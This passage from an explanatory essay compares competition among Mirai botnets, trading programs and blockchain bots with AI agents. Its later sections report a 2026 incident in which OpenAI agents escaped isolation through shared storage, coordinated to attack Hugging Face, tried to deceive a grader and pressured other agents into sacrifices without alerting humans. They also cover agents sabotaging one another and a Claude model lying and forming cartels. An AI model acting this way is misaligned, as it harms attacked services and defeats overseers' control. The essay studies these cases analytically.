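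Mirai's programs copied themselves and competed for devices, but they still depended on their operators. On an average day, the botnets gained 27,182 devices and lost 26,757. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, an earlier paper on the same research, concludes that they would have died out if people hadn't kept starting new infections. It also found that malware authors adopted strategies from their competitors. People decided which versions to keep spreading and what to change.

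Later botnets mostly infected different devices. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) tracked Hajime and Mozi, two descendants of Mirai, for eight months. Hajime had 10 ways into a device and Mozi had 15, but they shared only four. Each closed entrances to a device after infecting it. On any day, fewer than 1 percent of the internet addresses they occupied belonged to both. The researchers found only 611 possible takeovers of one botnet's device by the other, and that is probably an overcount, because internet providers sometimes move an address from one customer's device to another's.

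Nobody was improving either program by then. Hajime's developers had not updated it since 2018, and Mozi's operators had been under arrest since 2021. Yet each botnet still held well over 10,000 devices on an average day, and both were shrinking very slowly. A division of devices between rival programs can therefore be stable without agreement or continuing human effort, as long as the programs target different devices and can keep control of the ones they infect.

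Böck and colleagues suspect that the botnets' developers chose different ways into devices to avoid competition, since either could have adopted the other's publicly known methods. Botnets that overlapped with a stronger rival may instead have disappeared before the study began. Either explanation would favour specialists. Two of the 2018 Mirai versions also avoided competition by adding passwords common in particular regions.

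Blocking rivals from an infected device may be less common among botnets in general. *An Automated and Comprehensive Framework for IoT Botnet Detection and Analysis (IoT-BDA)* (2021) found that only 8 of 4,077 samples changed a device's firewall to keep competitors out. That count excludes programs that, like Mirai, shut down the vulnerable service instead.

### Trading programs that race each other

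Trading programs can beat rivals to a trade but can seldom remove them. Suppose a firm has offered to sell a share for £10.00 when news raises its value to £10.01. Other firms' programs race to buy the share at the old price, while the seller's program races to cancel the offer. Only one program wins, but all of them can compete in the next race.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market records show only the orders that succeed. The study used about nine weeks of messages from 2015 that included failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, which made it possible to see the losers as well as the winners.

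Races for each large company's shares occurred about once a minute and most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average prize was only about half of the smallest step by which the price could change, but races made up about a fifth of all trading. The researchers estimate that races act like a tax of about 0.005 percent, or £50 on £1 million of trades. Firms that post offers charge more to cover their losses to faster rivals, and the researchers estimate that this charge would be 17 percent lower without races. If the same held in stock markets worldwide, the sums at stake would be around $5 billion a year.

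Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of both the wins and the losses, so a fast firm loses often without going out of business. Selection works through profits and managers' decisions to pay for faster equipment or stop this kind of trading. The $5 billion is the prize, not the amount firms waste on speed, but as in a Tullock contest, each firm can gain by spending more even though the prize doesn't grow. Exchanges could weaken selection for speed by handling orders in small batches, so that arriving a millionth of a second earlier would usually bring no advantage.

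On a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, a program can take a rival's gain by copying its trade. Suppose a bot finds a digital token selling for $100 on one exchange and $105 on another. It submits a trade to buy 20 tokens at the lower price and sell them at the higher one, for a gain of $100 before fees. Other bots can see the trade while it waits to be added to the ledger. A rival copies it, names its own account as the one to be paid, and offers a higher fee to go first. The copy takes the $100 and closes the price gap, so the original trade fails, and the first bot may still have to pay a fee.

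*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) documented bidding wars on Ethereum, a large blockchain, in which bots repeatedly raised their fees to get ahead of one another. The prizes already amounted to millions of dollars in the trades the researchers could measure. Stock traders racing one another spend money on faster equipment, but much of the bots' spending went to whoever decided the order of the trades, who gained from the bidding without taking part in it.

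The profits soon grew. In *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2022) estimated that bots made $540.5 million in the 32 months to August 2021 from price gaps, forced sales of collateral and trades placed around other people's. They also tested an algorithm that copied profitable pending trades without analysing why they were profitable. On past data, it would have made about $35 million.

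Unlike the cheats that spread through Vaid's programming teams, a copied trade loses its value for the bot that found it. Many traders responded by sending their trades privately to those who assemble the ledger, so that other bots can't see them. On some newer networks with no public queue to copy from, bots instead flood the network with speculative attempts at trades. The research company Flashbots reported in *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) that such attempts were using over half the capacity of some large networks.

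### AI agents that gave up their own success

In the best-documented incident involving AI agents, most of the agents helped one another instead of fighting. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at the AI evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines what happened in July 2026 when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found that they could leave messages in a shared storage system. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, mostly in search of clues about how the test was scored.

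Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had worked out the answers in another way but believed that a grader would read their records and disqualify them for it. They looked for a way to deceive the grader that would work for everyone, and some of the experiments this required could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. One agent volunteered to test a method that might crash its system. It never reported back, and the others warned that the damage appeared permanent. Other agents arranged to send out information about the scoring process after their own runs had ended, when they could no longer use it.

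One agent that coordinated much of this work assigned others to recruit volunteers, particularly agents with little of their computing budget left. Some recruiters pressured a reluctant agent by telling it that it had no score left to lose and that its experiment could "save hundreds". It appears to have eventually agreed. Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it. After further urging, it reasoned that its prospects might already be near zero and that giving them up was rational.

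Many volunteers therefore thought they were giving up little, but the grader they feared didn't exist. According to the investigators, agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had. Because these volunteers gave up much more than they realized, the episode is weaker evidence of generosity than the outcome suggests.

Not every agent put the group first. The one that proposed reporting on the scoring process removed its own device shortly before finishing. It estimated the risk of spoiling its own result at more than 10 percent, perhaps more than 20, and expected the device to add little to what the group knew. Still, the investigators saw little sign of agents using the group's discoveries without contributing. Agents quarreled over shared equipment, and some used others' names, accidentally or perhaps deliberately. In response, at least 19 agents adopted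 digital signatures to prove who had written a message.

Each of these agents had its own score, and one agent's success did not reduce another's. The language models on the shared server in Paliskara and colleagues' experiment faced a harder choice, because one user's job could run only if another's did not.

### Whether copies behave like close kin

About 95 percent of the agents in the OpenAI incident ran the same model. Hamilton's rule, which describes when relatives should help each other, implies that identical copies should accept any sacrifice that helps the other copies more than it harms the one making it. Selection favours such sacrifices only if the copies' combined success determines what spreads.

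Training can create that link by rewarding a whole team. Suppose five agents work on separate problems and each has a 20 percent chance of success, so the team can expect one success. If one agent abandons its problem to gather information that raises the other four agents' chances to 40 percent, the team can expect 1.6 successes. Rewarding the team's total would strengthen the tendency to make this sacrifice, while rewarding each agent's own result would weaken it, because an agent that abandons its problem lowers its own expected score from 0.2 to zero.

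*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a forum post, suggests that OpenAI used team rewards and that the agents carried the resulting habits into a test where they no longer made sense. The post quotes OpenAI as saying that it trains groups of agents to communicate on the same task, and that unauthorised collaboration probably began as a generalisation from that training. In its statement, OpenAI doesn't say how it divided the rewards. One reply to the post suggests a simpler explanation, that agents trained to carry out a coordinator's instructions will follow similar instructions from anyone. The pressure from recruiters fits that explanation, but the first volunteers acted on their own initiative.

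Another post, *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational*, argues that selfish agents would agree in advance to such a scheme. Suppose 100 agents each have a 10 percent chance of success, and a lottery picks one to give up its run so that the others' chances rise to 20 percent. Before the draw, each agent's chance is 0.99 × 20, or 19.8 percent. After the draw, however, the chosen agent would do better to back out. The author partly withdrew the argument after a commenter pointed out that common training methods tend to reinforce backing out.

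Being copies is not enough to prevent conflict, since the three agents that sabotaged one another in Anthropic's experiment were copies too. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), four models played a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared fund. Researchers told them they were playing against either another AI agent or themselves. What the models were told significantly changed how much they cooperated, sometimes raising cooperation and sometimes lowering it. Nearly all the agents in the OpenAI incident were copies, so the incident can't show whether they would have been less helpful to a different model.

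When copies do cooperate, the competition can shift to outsiders, as it does among colicin-producing bacteria. In July 2026, the outsiders were OpenAI and Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack, more than 90 percent took part. The investigators found one that refused entirely and none that tried to alert a human. Such a group could compete strongly for resources because its members share discoveries and some will accept losses to benefit the others.

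In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns that if something in a shared environment leads one copy of an agent to misbehave, it may lead all the others to misbehave too. He adds that individually safe agents don't necessarily form a safe group. In 2025, for example, a hacking group divided an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless to the Claude agents that carried them out.

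Anderson also argues that attempts to shut down groups of rogue agents will favour the most persistent and secretive ones. As an example, he notes that OpenAI erased one message board without noticing it, and agents later built another. This isn't clearly selection, because the new agents inherited no messages from the old board and may have built another because they were the same kind of agent in the same situation. Training could still pass the behaviour on, since agents had been using such boards in training since May.

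He gives a clearer example of selection by a developer. Anthropic trained a Claude model to resist manipulation by hostile agents. The model then began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated contest between vending businesses. When the company left this training and some business training out of a later model, the behaviour disappeared. So a developer can make a model more ruthless toward competitors while trying only to protect it from them.

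### Gaps in the record

All these records over-represent conspicuous behaviour. Security researchers study programs that attack their decoys or that victims notice. A miner that uses little power and leaves other programs alone is harder to find, so coexistence may be more common than the published cases suggest. Failed designs are also missing, except in the London study, which included messages from the losing firms. Even that study covers only one exchange and can't show how many firms had already given up.

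AI companies mostly decide which incidents to disclose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents and has asked the companies to record such cases systematically and investigate the worst. Where records exist, there may be too many for people to read. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and warn that it may have described the agents too charitably.

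They also examined only agents that had used the message board or taken part in the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of others, and the report doesn't describe what those agents did when they got stuck.
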